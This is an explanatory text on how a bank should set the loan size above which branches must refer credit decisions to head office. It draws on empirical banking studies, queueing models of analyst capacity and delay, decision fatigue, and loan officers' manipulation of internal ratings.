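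### Why a bank can't just compare loans above and below its limit

Comparing losses on the loans head office decided with losses on those the branch decided can give a misleading estimate of d, because the limit makes the two groups of loans different. Suppose head office would lower the loss rate on every loan by 0.5 percentage points. Loans below the limit lose 1 per cent when the branch decides. Loans above it would lose 2.5 per cent if the branch decided, but lose 2 per cent because head office does. The bank observes only the 1 per cent and the 2 per cent, so it wrongly concludes that head office is worse.

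Liberti and Mian (2008), in *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, studied a multinational bank in Argentina whose rules made applicants more likely to need a senior officer's approval if they wanted a large, long-term or unsecured loan, had a poor credit history or worked in a volatile industry. Firms approved at high levels and firms approved at low levels did not later differ systematically in defaults or profits.

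That might mean the senior officers decided better, since they handled the riskier firms and did no worse. It might also mean very little, because Argentina's economic crisis of 2001 came soon afterwards, and defaults in a crisis are a poor guide to how risky a loan looked when the bank made it. The data also leave out rejected applicants, so they can't show whether either level turned away good borrowers.

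Comparing branches can mislead in the other direction. *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production* (Skrastins and Vig, 2019) uses data from a state-owned Indian bank with about 2,000 branches. Level 1 branches had the fewest layers of managers and level 3 the most. The table gives average results for small loans to individuals, in all areas and in metropolitan areas only.

| Branch | Debt late within a year | Return on loans | Debt late, metropolitan | Return, metropolitan |
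|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 4.6% | 6.6% | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| Level 2 | 3.9% | 7.4% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| Level 3 | 2.4% | 7.8% | 2.2% | 8.0% |

Branches with more layers appear to lend better in the first two columns of figures, but they were also more often in big cities, where borrowers differ. Among metropolitan branches alone, the ones with the most layers earned slightly less. Neither comparison shows how adding a layer would affect a particular branch.

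A bank could compare only loans just above and just below its limit, since these should be nearly alike. It would first have to check that managers weren't making loans smaller to keep them under the limit.

### Adding a layer above small loans

The Indian bank's rule for upgrading branches allowed a better comparison. When a branch's loans and deposits stayed above a set threshold for eight quarters, the bank upgraded it and put a more senior manager in charge. A new chief executive had fixed the thresholds before the study period (1999 to early 2006), so the bank wasn't choosing branches for their record on small loans.

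Skrastins and Vig looked at loans below 500,000 rupees, about $11,000, to individuals borrowing from the bank for the first time. A junior manager could approve these loans both before and after a branch was upgraded, but after the upgrade a more senior manager in the same branch could overrule him. The bank reorganised roughly 500 branches, upgrading some and downgrading others. Skrastins and Vig compared changes at these branches with changes over the same period at branches the bank did not reorganise. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between branches and any trend they all share.

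| Small loans | Average level | Change with one more layer |
|---|---|---|
| Total new lending per quarter | 1.18 million rupees | down 9.9% |
| Average loan | 56,000 rupees | down 5.4% |
| Share of debt 60 or more days late within a year | 4.2% | up 1.4 points |
| Return on loans | 7.0% | down 1.0 point |
| Spread of loan sizes (standard deviation) | 57,600 rupees | down 9.5% |

The branches lent less, and their loans performed worse. The narrower spread of loan sizes suggests why. A manager who knows his borrowers will lend different amounts to two people with the same paperwork, and managers did this less after an upgrade.

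The quality gap for these loans therefore had the opposite sign from that in the example. When Skrastins and Vig compared branches only with others in the same district and quarter, returns fell by 0.6 points instead of 1.0, so d was perhaps between −0.6 and −1.0 per cent. The late payments suggest a similar figure. If all the extra late debt had ended in default and the bank had recovered 40 per cent of it, as it did on secured loans, it would have lost between 0.5 and 0.8 per cent of the money lent. On those figures, the bank should refer none of these loans.

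These numbers shouldn't be used unadjusted in the formula for a head office, though. The extra manager sat in the same branch, whereas an analyst at head office is further from the borrower, which should make s larger, and is probably more specialised, which should make e larger. The loans were also tiny for business lending, averaging about $1,300, and loans that small seldom come with audited accounts for a superior to read.

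Upgraded branches had been growing and got new managers, but there is fairly good evidence that neither harmed their loans. The branches showed no unusual trend before the upgrade, and lending didn't get worse when the bank rotated managers without adding a layer. Going from level 2 to level 3 also cut returns about twice as much as going from level 1 to level 2, as one would expect if information is lost at each layer.

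The evidence is weaker on removing a layer, which is what a bank would do if it raised its limit. Branches that the bank downgraded did not clearly improve. Skrastins and Vig suggest that surplus staff stayed on because Indian labour law and relocation costs made them hard to move. Where a growing branch in the same district could absorb them, downgrading seems to have helped about as much as upgrading had hurt, but the estimates are imprecise. A bank that adds a layer by mistake may therefore not be able to undo the harm by removing it.

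### Larger loans and corrupt branches

An upgrade had the reverse effect on larger loans. The new manager's approval limit was higher, so the branch could decide loans it had previously sent to a regional office or above. The chance that a branch made any such loan in a given quarter rose by 3.3 percentage points, or about a fifth, and the terms became less uniform.

Skrastins and Vig take this as further evidence that information gets lost on the way up. Delay may also have contributed. A decision inside the branch took about 10 days, and one outside it took two months because the files went by post. They do not report separately whether the larger loans performed better, so the result is better evidence about the effect of delay than about d. For small and large loans together, defaults still rose and returns still fell. However, the regional offices gained time for other work, which the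 study could not put a value on.

The results reversed in the most corrupt states. A survey by the anti-corruption group Transparency International measured the share of people in each Indian state who had paid a bribe for banking services, mostly to get a loan. The share ranged from 1.2 per cent in West Bengal to 39.2 per cent in Bihar. The estimates suggest that an extra layer would raise the share of late debt by about 2.7 percentage points in a state like West Bengal and lower it by about 0.8 percentage points in one like Bihar.

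The Bihar figure is rough because it comes from fitting a straight line through all the states, but it is consistent with the three parts of d. A manager who takes bribes of 5 to 10 per cent of a loan, as the survey found, is lending for reasons of his own, so m is large. A superior who knows much less about the borrower can still make better decisions than a manager who knows everything but lends in return for bribes.

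### Which information counts higher up

If soft information gets lost on the way to head office, senior officers should rely on it less. Liberti and Mian tested this with the credit files of all 424 corporate clients of the Argentine bank in 1998. All were large firms, with sales above 50 million pesos (then 50 million dollars). A loan officer collected the information on each firm. Depending on the firm, he then either set its credit limit himself or sent the file up through as many as four further levels. Loan officers decided 27 per cent of the cases, and the next level another 37 per cent.

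The files contained hard information, such as profits and debts from audited accounts, and the officer's own grades, from 1 to 7, for things like the quality of the firm's management. Information that someone can write down as a grade isn't entirely soft, but a distant reader still can't check it.

To account for differences between loans, Liberti and Mian compared firms whose information came from the same officer and controlled for the characteristics that the bank's rules used to assign a level. The rules had cutoffs, so fairly similar firms could be assigned to different levels.

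At the upper three levels, credit limits followed the accounts much more closely, and the officers' grades much less closely, than at the lower levels. Raising a firm's score on the accounts by a hundredth of a standard deviation (a standard deviation is roughly the typical difference from the average) added about 0.8 per cent more to its credit limit at a high level than at a low one. The same improvement in the officer's grades added about 0.7 per cent less.

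The change came abruptly at the third level. Second-level officers always worked in the same branch as the loan officer, but some third-level officers worked elsewhere. Of the 54 firms whose cases stopped at the third level, 17 had an approver in the branch and 37 had one outside it. The approvers inside the branch gave more weight to the grades. The sample is small, but it suggests that s depends more on distance than on rank. The loss was also smaller when the loan officer had at least seven years at the bank, perhaps because senior staff had learned how to read his grades. A bank could therefore reduce s, and make referral more worthwhile, by having the same analyst deal with the same few branches for years.

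These results show where s is likely to be large, but not whether d is positive or negative, because an analyst who ignores a manager's opinion may be ignoring either real knowledge or flattery. Suppose e and m together come to 0.7 per cent. For a manufacturer with audited accounts, s might be 0.1 per cent, which would make d 0.6 per cent and the limit $50,000. For a restaurant that takes mostly cash and keeps poor books, s might be 0.6 per cent, which would make d 0.1 per cent and raise the limit to $300,000, even though restaurant loans look riskier on paper.

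Senior officers don't always ignore soft information, however. Liberti (2005), in *How Does Organizational Form Matter?*, examined approvals at the same bank and found that officers at higher levels relied more on the loan officer's judgement when the accounts were unreliable, because they were out of date, the auditor had expressed reservations or no leading firm had audited them. Stein's argument needs the assumption that soft information can't move up a hierarchy, which is therefore too strong. Passing it up takes effort, but people make that effort when they have nothing better to go on.

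### Giving loan officers more authority

The studies so far can't distinguish a manager who learns less from one who learns just as much but can't communicate it. *Initiative, Incentives and Soft Information* (Liberti, 2003) looks at effort more directly. In September 2000, a foreign bank in Argentina gave some of its corporate loan officers full responsibility for their clients. These officers no longer reported to the head of their unit, and their pay scheme stayed the same. Others got partial authority because their unit heads now had clients of their own and less time to supervise. One unit didn't change and served as the comparison group.

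An outside firm surveyed the bank's clients in 1999 and 2001, asking them to rate their loan officer from 1 to 7. For officers with full authority, ratings for time spent on the client and ease of contact rose by 6 to 8 per cent relative to the comparison group. Complaints to the bank about officers also fell. Officers with full authority relied more on soft information when setting loan prices than those with partial authority did, so the change went beyond spending less time on reports to their superiors. Sales of other services to the same clients rose by 14 to 16 per cent, and the bank's profits from them rose too.

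This is what Aghion and Tirole's theory predicts, but the evidence is thin. The bank had only about 25 such officers, and one regression for those who gained full authority used 18 observations. The bank also didn't choose them at random, since they were older than their colleagues and had about a year more experience. In 1999, officers who had a unit head to themselves got better ratings than those who shared one, which is some sign of the older theory of supervision. They may also have had more difficult clients, who needed more attention.

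Clients may also be poor judges of how well a loan officer protects the bank. Liberti points out that long lunches and golf could raise these ratings, just as hard work could. The results suggest that s includes some lost effort, and therefore that d is smaller than a test on old files would indicate. They don't show how much smaller, because ratings of attentiveness don't measure loan losses.

### When everyone can see more

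Better records could shift lending decisions either to head office or to the branch. Head office needs the branch manager less if it can look up a borrower's history itself. But the manager also decides better with that history, and he finds it harder to justify a bad loan to someone who can look up the same record.

Liberti, Seru and Vig (2021), in *Information, Credit, and Organization*, studied a case where this happened suddenly. Argentina's central bank ran a credit registry that showed lenders what a borrower owed to other banks and how those banks rated the borrower. Until July 1998, it shared this information only for borrowers who owed more than $200,000 or had a poor rating. Then CD-ROMs made the data cheap to distribute, and the central bank dropped the threshold. About 1,300 clients of one large international bank became visible in the registry. They were more than half of the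 bank's borrowers but had only about 12 per cent of its lending.

The bank responded by delegating. The number of approval levels fell by more than half a level on average for the newly visible borrowers and didn't change for borrowers who had been in the registry all along. But it did not fall for borrowers whom other banks rated worse than this bank had, and the bank lent them less and charged them a higher rate. Loan officers with mostly newly visible clients handled about twice as many borrowers as before, and their managers spent more time looking for new business.

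The bank's profit on the newly visible borrowers rose from 9.4 to 12 per cent of the amount lent, and their default rate did not change. The registry came before delegation and would have improved lending whoever decided, because it let the bank lend more to good borrowers and less to bad ones. It would therefore be a mistake to credit the extra profit to delegation. Costs fell by about 1.1 per cent of the amount lent, probably in part because fewer people approved each loan.

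Unchanged defaults are some evidence that d was small for these borrowers once the registry covered them, but not proof, since better information could have reduced defaults by as much as delegation raised them. The bank's behaviour may be better evidence. Its managers could have used the new records to decide more loans themselves, but they gave the decisions to loan officers, which is the right response to a fall in d under the formula.

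### Discretion under the wrong pay

Most of this evidence favours the branch, but it comes from banks where loan officers had reason to care whether borrowers repaid. The Indian bank held its managers responsible for defaults for up to about three years, even after they moved to another branch. They earned little extra for results in any one year and mainly hoped for promotion or a better posting.

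Agarwal and Ben-David studied a pay experiment at a bank that rewarded loan officers for the volume they lent. Lending rose by 31 per cent and defaults by 28 per cent. The officers were no worse at judging borrowers, but they now had a reason to approve people they would previously have turned down, so the change raised m in the formula.

The effect could exceed the rest of d. If 4 per cent of a bank's loans normally default and each default costs half the loan, 28 per cent more defaults would cost the bank about 0.56 per cent more of the money lent. If head office could catch all the extra bad loans, the example's gap would rise from 0.5 to 1.06 per cent and the limit would fall to about $28,000.

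Head office probably couldn't catch all the bad loans that volume pay encourages. The officer who wants the loan approved also writes the file, and volume pay gives him as much reason to flatter the borrower there as to approve the loan himself. If head office caught half, the gap would be 0.78 per cent and the limit about $38,000. With that limit, analysts would see nearly twice as many loans as at $60,000, and the bank would still bear half the extra losses on every loan they decided. Changing the pay would prevent the extra losses and let the bank keep the $60,000 limit.

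## When head office cannot review everything it should

In the example, a limit of $60,000 sends 241 loans a year to head office, which needs about 960 hours to decide them. So far we have assumed that the bank can buy those hours at $90 each. Suppose instead that head office has 500 hours for this work and can't get more this year, because good credit analysts take a long time to hire and train. At 4 hours a loan, it can decide 125 loans. Each loan it decides now displaces another, so the limit depends on how many loans there are of each size, a number that dropped out of the earlier formula.

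### The capacity rule

Head office should spend its hours on the largest loans, where a central decision saves the most. With N loans a year as before, let F(t) be the share of them no larger than t, h the hours each review takes and H the hours available. The limit then solves

N × (1 − F(t)) × h = H

The left side is the time head office needs when the limit is t. In the example, head office can decide 1.25 per cent of the loans, so the limit is about $92,800, because 1.25 per cent of the loans are larger than that.

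A bank can set this limit without a formula for the distribution of loan sizes. It lists last year's loans from largest to smallest and sets the limit at the size of the 125th. It doesn't need to know the exact quality gap either, only that the gap is wide enough for head office to run short of hours. If the gap were 0.25 per cent, the earlier formula would give a higher limit of $120,000, and head office would need only 340 of its 500 hours. The bank should then use that limit and give the analysts other work.

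If the analysts have no other work and the bank pays them anyway, their wages are not a cost of referring a loan, so the bank should lower the limit until they are busy. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) derives a similar rule for choosing whom to contact about a service with a fixed number of slots. The best cutoff is the lower of the one that just fills the slots and the one that gets the most out of each slot.

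If the bank's volume doubles to 20,000 loans and head office still has 500 hours, the limit rises to about $147,000. Branches then decide $100,000 loans that used to go to head office, even though neither the loans nor the branches have changed.

### What another hour is worth

One more hour would give head office a quarter of the time it needs to decide another loan, which would be one just under $92,800. If the branch decides that loan, the bank loses $464 on average from the quality gap and spends $60 on the manager's time, a total of $524. A central decision costs $360, which would save $164, or $41 for each of the analyst's four hours. This $41 is the shadow price of attention when central hours are fixed, meaning the amount one more hour would save after covering its wage cost.

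The general result comes from minimizing the total cost C(t) while keeping to the hours available. The usual method is to attach a price, λ, to any hours used beyond H, and minimize

C(t) + λ × [N(1 − F(t))h − H]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

N f(t) × (c_L + d·t − c_C − λh) = 0

and therefore

λ = (c_L + d·t − c_C) / h

t = (c_C + λh − c_L) / d

The second line is the earlier formula with an hour of central time priced at $131 ($90 + $41). The density f(t) cancels as before, but λ depends on the distribution because the capacity rule does.

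The shadow price is the most the bank should pay for an extra hour of the analysts' time. Here, that makes overtime worth buying at $120 an hour, but not a contractor at $150. If the analysts could save the bank $200 an hour by chasing overdue loans, the bank should raise the limit so that they spend less time reviewing.

Using the average value of an hour for these decisions would be a mistake, because the analysts already review the loans where they help most. Their 500 hours save the bank about $137,000 a year compared with leaving everything to the branches, or $273 an hour after wages. But having 500 hours instead of 962 costs the bank only about $7,800 a year, because head office added little to the loans it no longer reviews.

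### Heavy and thin tails

The few enormous loans in the example give its distribution a heavy tail. Suppose another bank also makes 10,000 loans averaging $15,000, with none below $5,000, but its loan sizes follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. The number of loans above a given size then falls by 63 per cent for every $10,000 increase in that size. Only 41 of this bank's loans exceed $60,000, and reviewing them takes 163 hours.

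| Central hours | Limit, heavy tail | Value of an extra hour above its wage | Limit, thin tail | Value of an extra hour above its wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $271,400 | $264 | $64,900 | $6 |
| 250 | $147,400 | $109 | $60,000 | none |
| 500 | $92,800 | $41 | $60,000 | none |
| 750 | $70,800 | $14 | $60,000 | none |
| 962 or more | $60,000 | none | $60,000 | none |

With 100 hours, both banks are short of time, but the shortage hardly matters to the bank with the thin tail. The loans it can't review are only slightly larger than $60,000, where a central decision is barely worth the time it takes. The other bank has to leave loans of $250,000 to its branches.

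When hours are short, doubling the loan volume multiplies the heavy-tailed bank's limit by about 1.6, however high it already is, but adds about $6,900 to the thin-tailed bank's limit. To judge how badly it needs analysts, a bank therefore has to count its large loans rather than rely on its average loan size.

### How long to spend on each loan

Head office could also fit in more reviews by making each one shorter. *A Theory of Hierarchies Based on Limited Managerial Attention* (Geanakoplos and Milgrom, 1988) treats a manager's time this way. In its model, managers divide resources among units whose costs they don't fully know. The longer a manager studies a unit, the more accurately he sees its costs, but his time is limited. Everyone in the model wants the same thing, so all mistakes come from a lack of information.

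Suppose a 4-hour review still improves on the branch's decision by 0.5 per cent of the loan, while a 2-hour review improves on it by 0.375 per cent and an 8-hour review by 0.6 per cent. With 500 hours, head office can avoid about $174,000 of losses by giving 125 loans 4 hours each, $164,000 by giving 250 loans 2 hours each, or $166,000 by giving about 62 loans 8 hours each. Four hours is best, but the differences are small, so a bank that finds it hard to change its limit can change the length of its reviews instead and lose little.

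Geanakoplos and Milgrom also asked how many managers a firm should have. Garicano and Prat (2011) explain in their survey of this research, *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, that the number falls as wages rise and increases with the value of information. It first rises and then falls with the managers' ability, because poor managers aren't worth their wages and a few very good ones can achieve all the available savings.

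The same pattern holds for the bank if it can again hire as many analyst hours as it likes. When a review takes 6 hours, the best limit is $96,000 and head office needs about 710 hours a year. If better analysts do the same review in 2 hours, the limit falls so far that head office needs 1,900 hours, and at 1 hour it needs 7,600. At half an hour, head office decides loans both better and more cheaply than the branch, so it decides all 10,000, which takes only 5,000 hours.

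### Waiting

The capacity rule adds up hours over a whole year, so it counts an analyst's idle hours in January as available for loans that arrive in March. Loans arrive at random, so some wait for review even when there are enough hours in total.

Suppose head office has 1,000 hours, slightly more than the 962 that a $60,000 limit requires. One analyst spends 4 hours a day on reviews for 250 days, so she can decide one loan a day on average, though some take much longer than others. When no loan is waiting, she does other useful work, so a review still costs $360.

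The simplest model of this is an M/M/1 queue, in which loans arrive independently of one another, review times follow an exponential distribution, and a single analyst takes the loans in order. If loans arrive at a rate of *a* per day and she can decide *m* per day, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(*m* − *a*) days. With a $60,000 limit, she gets 0.962 loans a day, or 96 per cent of what she can handle, and the average loan takes 1/0.038, or about 26 working days. With an $80,000 limit, she gets 0.625 loans a day and the average loan takes 2.7 days.

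The difference is so large because she can't use a quiet day to review loans that haven't arrived yet. When four arrive together, she falls behind, and with only 4 per cent of her time to spare, she may need weeks to catch up.

If each day that a loan waits or is under review costs the bank $20, the limit should rise. Let u be the share of her capacity in use. On average there are u/(1 − u) loans at head office, so over 250 days the bank pays for 250 × u/(1 − u) case-days. One more referral a year raises u by 1/250, which adds 1/(1 − u)² case-days. The new loan's own time at head office accounts for 1/(1 − u) of these. The rest is extra delay for the loans behind it. The best limit solves

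t = (300 + 20/(1 − u)²) / 0.005

where u itself depends on t. The solution is about $83,400. The analyst then gets 147 loans a year and is busy 59 per cent of the time. The last loan referred costs $48 in its own delay and another $69 in delay to other loans. A bank that counted only the first cost would set the limit at about $73,700.

| Limit | Loans referred | Capacity used | Days to a decision | Yearly cost of delay | Yearly saving after delay |
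|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 241 | 96% | 26 | $127,000 | $17,000 |
| $65,000 | 213 | 85% | 6.8 | $29,000 | $115,000 |
| $70,000 | 191 | 76% | 4.2 | $16,000 | $127,000 |
| $83,400 | 147 | 59% | 2.4 | $7,000 | $132,000 |
| $100,000 | 112 | 45% | 1.8 | $4,000 | $130,000 |

The last column compares each limit with leaving every loan to the branches. At $60,000, delay costs nearly as much as the $144,000 that central review would otherwise save. One extra referral a year at that limit adds about 700 case-days, almost all of them for other borrowers. Setting the limit too high costs very little by comparison, so a bank that doesn't know how busy its analysts are should choose a higher limit.

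Delay can also narrow the quality gap. Garicano and Prat describe models by Timothy Van Zandt in which a slow hierarchy bases decisions on outdated information, so firms do better with fewer layers when conditions change quickly. If each week of waiting narrowed the bank's gap by 0.05 percentage points, a five-week queue would halve it.

### Shortening the queue without raising the limit

The average wait depends on how busy the analyst is and how much review times vary. *Capacity Control in a Single-Server Diagnostic--Treatment Queue with Heterogeneous Treatment Modes* (2026) makes this point about patients referred to a clinic. Two changes that leave the clinic equally busy can produce different average delays if one makes treatment times vary more.

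The standard result is the Pollaczek–Khintchine formula. The average wait before a review starts is

u/(1 − u) × (1 + v)/2 × average review time

where v is the variance of review times divided by the square of their average. In the M/M/1 queue v is 1. If every review took exactly a day, v would be zero and the wait would halve. With a $60,000 limit, the average loan would take 14 days instead of 26, and the best limit would fall from $83,400 to about $78,100. A bank might get some of this benefit by sending very complicated loans to a separate analyst.

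The bank could also pay for spare analyst time. Lederer (2019), in *Economics of Information Processing in Operations Organizations*, modelled each department of a hierarchy as an M/M/1 queue and chose its capacity by weighing the cost of staff against the cost of delay. Suppose the analysts have nothing else to do between loans, so the bank pays $360 for every review they have time for, whether or not they do one. The cheapest amount of spare capacity is then √(20a/360) reviews a day. With a $60,000 limit this comes to 0.23, so the bank should pay for about 1,190 hours and expect the analysts to be idle for a fifth of them. If the bank can also choose the limit, it should raise it to about $81,800 and pay for about 790 hours, because idle time and delay push the cost of a central decision above $360.

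Lederer found that the higher departments of a hierarchy should be less busy than the lower ones. A firm has to divide extra low-level staff among many departments, but extra staff at the top all work on the same queue. The pattern could reverse if wages rose steeply with rank, as they do in most banks, so the finding is a better argument against judging head office by how busy it is than for giving executives spare time.

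The case for delegation gets stronger as delay does more harm, but a firm can also respond to urgency by hiring more workers. Patacconi (2005), in *Optimal Coordination in Hierarchies*, modelled a firm that cares about both its wage bill and delay. When delay matters more, junior managers take on a larger share of the work of coordinating others. But Patacconi also cites a result from *Queues and Hierarchies* (Beggs, 2001), which studies firms where low-paid unskilled workers handle most tasks and the rest pass up through several layers. In those firms, greater urgency need not lead to more decentralisation, because it may be cheaper to hire more low-ability workers and so reduce the time tasks spend in queues.

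When only some loans are urgent, the bank can give them their own limit. If a few borrowers need money urgently and each day of delay on their loans costs the bank $100 instead of $20, the best limit for those loans is about $122,000, while the limit for other loans stays close to $83,400.

### A limit that changes with the queue

A fixed limit sends the same loans to an analyst whether she has nothing to do or ten files on her desk. *Optimal Targeting in Dynamic Systems* (2025) considers a similar choice, whether to admit a patient to a queue. The benefit needed to justify admission depends on the current length of the queue, because each admission delays patients who arrive later.

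For the bank, the best limit is about $70,000 when head office has no loans, $79,000 when it has one and $100,000 when it has four. Adjusting the limit this way saves about $1,100 a year more than a fixed limit of $83,400. The gain is small because the fixed limit already keeps the queue short most of the time. Branch managers would have to check the queue before deciding each loan, which would probably cost more than $1,100. A bank might still want a simple emergency rule, such as raising the limit to $120,000 whenever more than ten loans are waiting.

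*Customer Service Operations* (2026) provides some support for simple rules of this kind. In its model, a gatekeeper makes a set number of attempts at a customer's problem and then transfers it. The number depends on how congested the system is. This rule was the best possible policy in over 95 per cent of the instances tested, and the average loss from using it was at most 0.006 per cent. Because the rule takes account of congestion, the result doesn't show that a firm can ignore its queue.

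### When more referrals make each review worse

So far we have assumed that the quality of a review doesn't depend on how many loans are referred. If analysts pay less attention to each loan when they have more to review, each additional referral makes all the other reviews slightly worse.

Let d(n) be the quality gap when head office reviews n loans a year, and M the total money in those loans. Adding a loan of size t avoids a loss of d(n)·t on that loan. It also narrows the gap on all the others, which costs M × |d′(n)|, where d′(n) is the change in the gap per extra loan. The best limit is therefore

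t = (c_C − c_L + M × |d′(n)|) / d(n)

Compared with the basic formula, the top is larger and the bottom is smaller, and both changes raise the limit.

For example, suppose the gap starts at 0.5 per cent and falls in a straight line to zero at 1,000 referrals a year, when head office is so overloaded that it decides no better than the branches.

| Loans referred | Limit | Quality gap | Loan losses avoided | Saving after time costs |
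|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | $104,000 | 0.45% | $147,000 | $115,000 |
| 241 | $60,000 | 0.38% | $164,000 | $92,000 |
| 500 | $36,800 | 0.25% | $138,000 | −$12,000 |
| 1,000 | $23,200 | 0 | 0 | −$300,000 |

The best limit is about $104,000. With a limit of $60,000, referring one more loan would avoid $228 of losses on that loan but add $217 of losses on the others. The net saving would be $11, while the extra time would cost $300.

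Even if the analysts' time were free, the bank should refer only 250 loans. Each referral beyond that increases loan losses, and referring 500 instead of 250 would add about $26,000 a year. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports the same pattern when people review AI agents' actions, with safety highest at some referral rate below 100 per cent.

The result depends on how fast attention falls. If the gap reached zero at 2,000 referrals instead of 1,000, the best limit would be about $84,400.

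Some evidence from a bank suggests that tired reviewers make worse decisions. In *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, Baer and Schnall (2021) examined 26,501 decisions by 30 credit officers on whether to let borrowers change the terms of their loans. Each officer made an average of 46 decisions a day. For a typical application, the chance of approval was 36 per cent before 11 in the morning and about 4 percentage points lower between noon and 2. It recovered in the afternoon and fell again after 5. Borrowers were more likely to repay if the officers approved the change, so Baer and Schnall estimated that deciding every case as the officers did in the early morning would have brought in another $509,023 in the month studied.

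That figure is rather uncertain because it comes from an estimated 32 extra loans repaid and assumes that approval caused the repayment. Officers may have approved borrowers who looked more reliable in ways the data didn't record. The study also used time of day to measure fatigue, and different kinds of cases may come up at different times, although Baer and Schnall argue that the order of cases doesn't explain their results.

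Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They used 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to be seen, and fixed their methods before they had the data. In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of a shift, who had worked for an average of six and a half hours, took calls from the same pool of patients as nurses who had worked for about half an hour. The nurses near the end of a shift were no more likely than the others to fall back on their usual rating or to rate callers as more urgent. In an earlier set of calls, Andersson and colleagues had found a pattern by time of day that looked like fatigue, but they considered it unreliable because the mix of patients also changes during the day.

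This is the stronger study, and it casts doubt on a large effect from tiredness alone, but it doesn't rule out the model. The nurses took only about 21 calls in a typical shift, most of them short, and the study measured whether their ratings changed, not whether they were right. The model also requires only that reviews get worse as referrals increase, which could happen because analysts hurry or stop expecting to find anything. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study closer to this situation, which found that financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate as they issued more in a day, based on 386,924 forecasts.

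The number of warnings may matter more than the total workload. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined how 112 doctors and nurse practitioners responded to computer reminders about recommended care. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept any given one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference, and their acceptance of new reminders didn't decline over the months. The study compared clinicians with one another, so those who got more reminders may have differed in other ways. It also counted acceptance, although ignoring a reminder is sometimes the right decision.

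If loan analysts behave similarly, the bank should first look for referrals that rarely change a decision, such as yearly renewals for borrowers whose circumstances haven't changed. Removing 50 of these from the 241 would save 200 hours. In the fatigue model, it would also widen the gap on the remaining loans from 0.38 to 0.40 per cent without changing the limit.

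## Choosing what the limit should measure: amount, expected loss or confidence

When the limit is set in dollars, large yearly loan renewals go to head office even if they are easy to decide. The amount is easy to check, but it is only a rough guide to the loss that a central decision would avoid. A $100,000 loan to a dentist who pledges her building gets the same treatment as a $100,000 loan to a new nightclub with nothing to pledge, although a mistake about the nightclub is more likely and more expensive.

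The bank could instead base the limit on a loan's expected loss, or on how sure the manager says he is of his decision. Either measure can identify the loans worth referring better than the amount does. But the manager often supplies these numbers himself, so they are easier to manipulate than the loan amount.

### Capping the expected loss

A bank that rates its borrowers estimates each one's probability of default, the chance that the borrower stops paying. To get the expected loss, it multiplies this by the loss given default (the share of the debt it would fail to recover) and the exposure at default (what the borrower would then owe, roughly the amount of the loan). If a branch may approve any loan with an expected loss of up to $600, the largest loan it can approve is $600 divided by the product of the probability of default and the loss given default.

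| Probability of default | Largest loan if the bank would lose 40% | Largest loan if it would lose 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| 2% | $75,000 | $300,000 |
| 5% | $30,000 | $120,000 |

The $600 limit on expected loss can be derived in the same way as the size limit. A referral costs an extra $300, so if head office can avoid about half the expected loss, the branch should refer loans with an expected loss above $600. If a borrower has a 2.5 per cent chance of default and a default would lose 40 per cent of the loan, the expected loss reaches $600 at a loan of $60,000, the limit in the basic example. That size limit is too low for safer borrowers and too high for riskier ones.

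Suppose half the example's borrowers have a 1 per cent chance of default and half have a 4 per cent chance. The best limits are then $150,000 for the safer borrowers and $37,500 for the riskier ones. Head office decides 274 loans a year instead of 241, and the bank saves about $20,000 more than it would with a single limit of $60,000.

That is only $2 for each of the 10,000 loans, or two minutes of a manager's time. If rating a borrower took ten minutes, rating all of them would cost $100,000. The bank should rate only borrowers who want more than $37,500, because the branch decides smaller loans whatever the rating. About 487 borrowers want more than that, so rating them would cost about $4,900 and leave a gain of $15,000.

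A bank that already rates its borrowers to set interest rates or calculate its capital can use those ratings to set branch limits too, at little extra cost. Canara Bank's limits depend partly on the borrower's rating. But building a reliable rating system takes a lot of work. The Bank for International Settlements publishes 39 pages of minimum requirements for using internal ratings to calculate capital. A bank that uses ratings only for its branch limits doesn't have to meet them, but it faces many of the same problems.

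### Ratings that the manager can influence

Suppose a borrower with a 2 per cent chance of default wants $100,000. The expected loss is $800, so the manager has to refer the loan. If the manager can improve the rating to 1.5 per cent, the expected loss falls to $600 and he can approve the loan himself. The amount is harder to misstate than the rating, although he may be able to split the loan in two.

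There is good evidence that loan officers distort ratings. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, examined 10,568 ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. Loan officers answered seven questions on matters such as management quality, and a computer model combined the answers with the firm's accounts to give a rating from 1 to 8. The officers could then override it. When a rating needed a second person's approval, they proposed a rating one notch higher in roughly one case in five.

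The reviewers reversed about one in six overrides but rarely corrected generous answers to the seven questions. Experienced officers had apparently noticed this, because they inflated the parts of the rating that reviewers were least likely to correct.

These results come mostly from comparing banks with different rules. At the one bank where many ratings needed approval and many didn't, the effect was smaller, and it became uncertain once Brown and colleagues adjusted for the officers' experience. Approval also depended on the officer's rank and how much the client owed, so officers couldn't avoid review by improving a rating. The study therefore doesn't measure how far a manager would go to stay under a limit, but it suggests that he could often move a rating by a notch without anyone correcting it.

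Managers can manipulate a rating even when it leaves out their opinions. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, studied nearly 250,000 applications for retail loans at a bank whose ratings used only hard information. Officers whose pay depended on the volume they lent manipulated the ratings, which reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

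Outside checks can help correct ratings. *Internal Loan Ratings, Supervision, and Procyclical Leverage* (Gaul, Jones and colleagues, 2025) studied large American loans shared by several lenders. Ratings tended to get worse over a loan's life, which suggests that banks had set them too high at first. Among loans with similar features, such as size, regulators chose at random which ones to examine. The examinations led to downgrades, and banks also revised their ratings of other loans in the same industry. A bank that checks a sample of its managers' ratings might therefore improve the rest as well.

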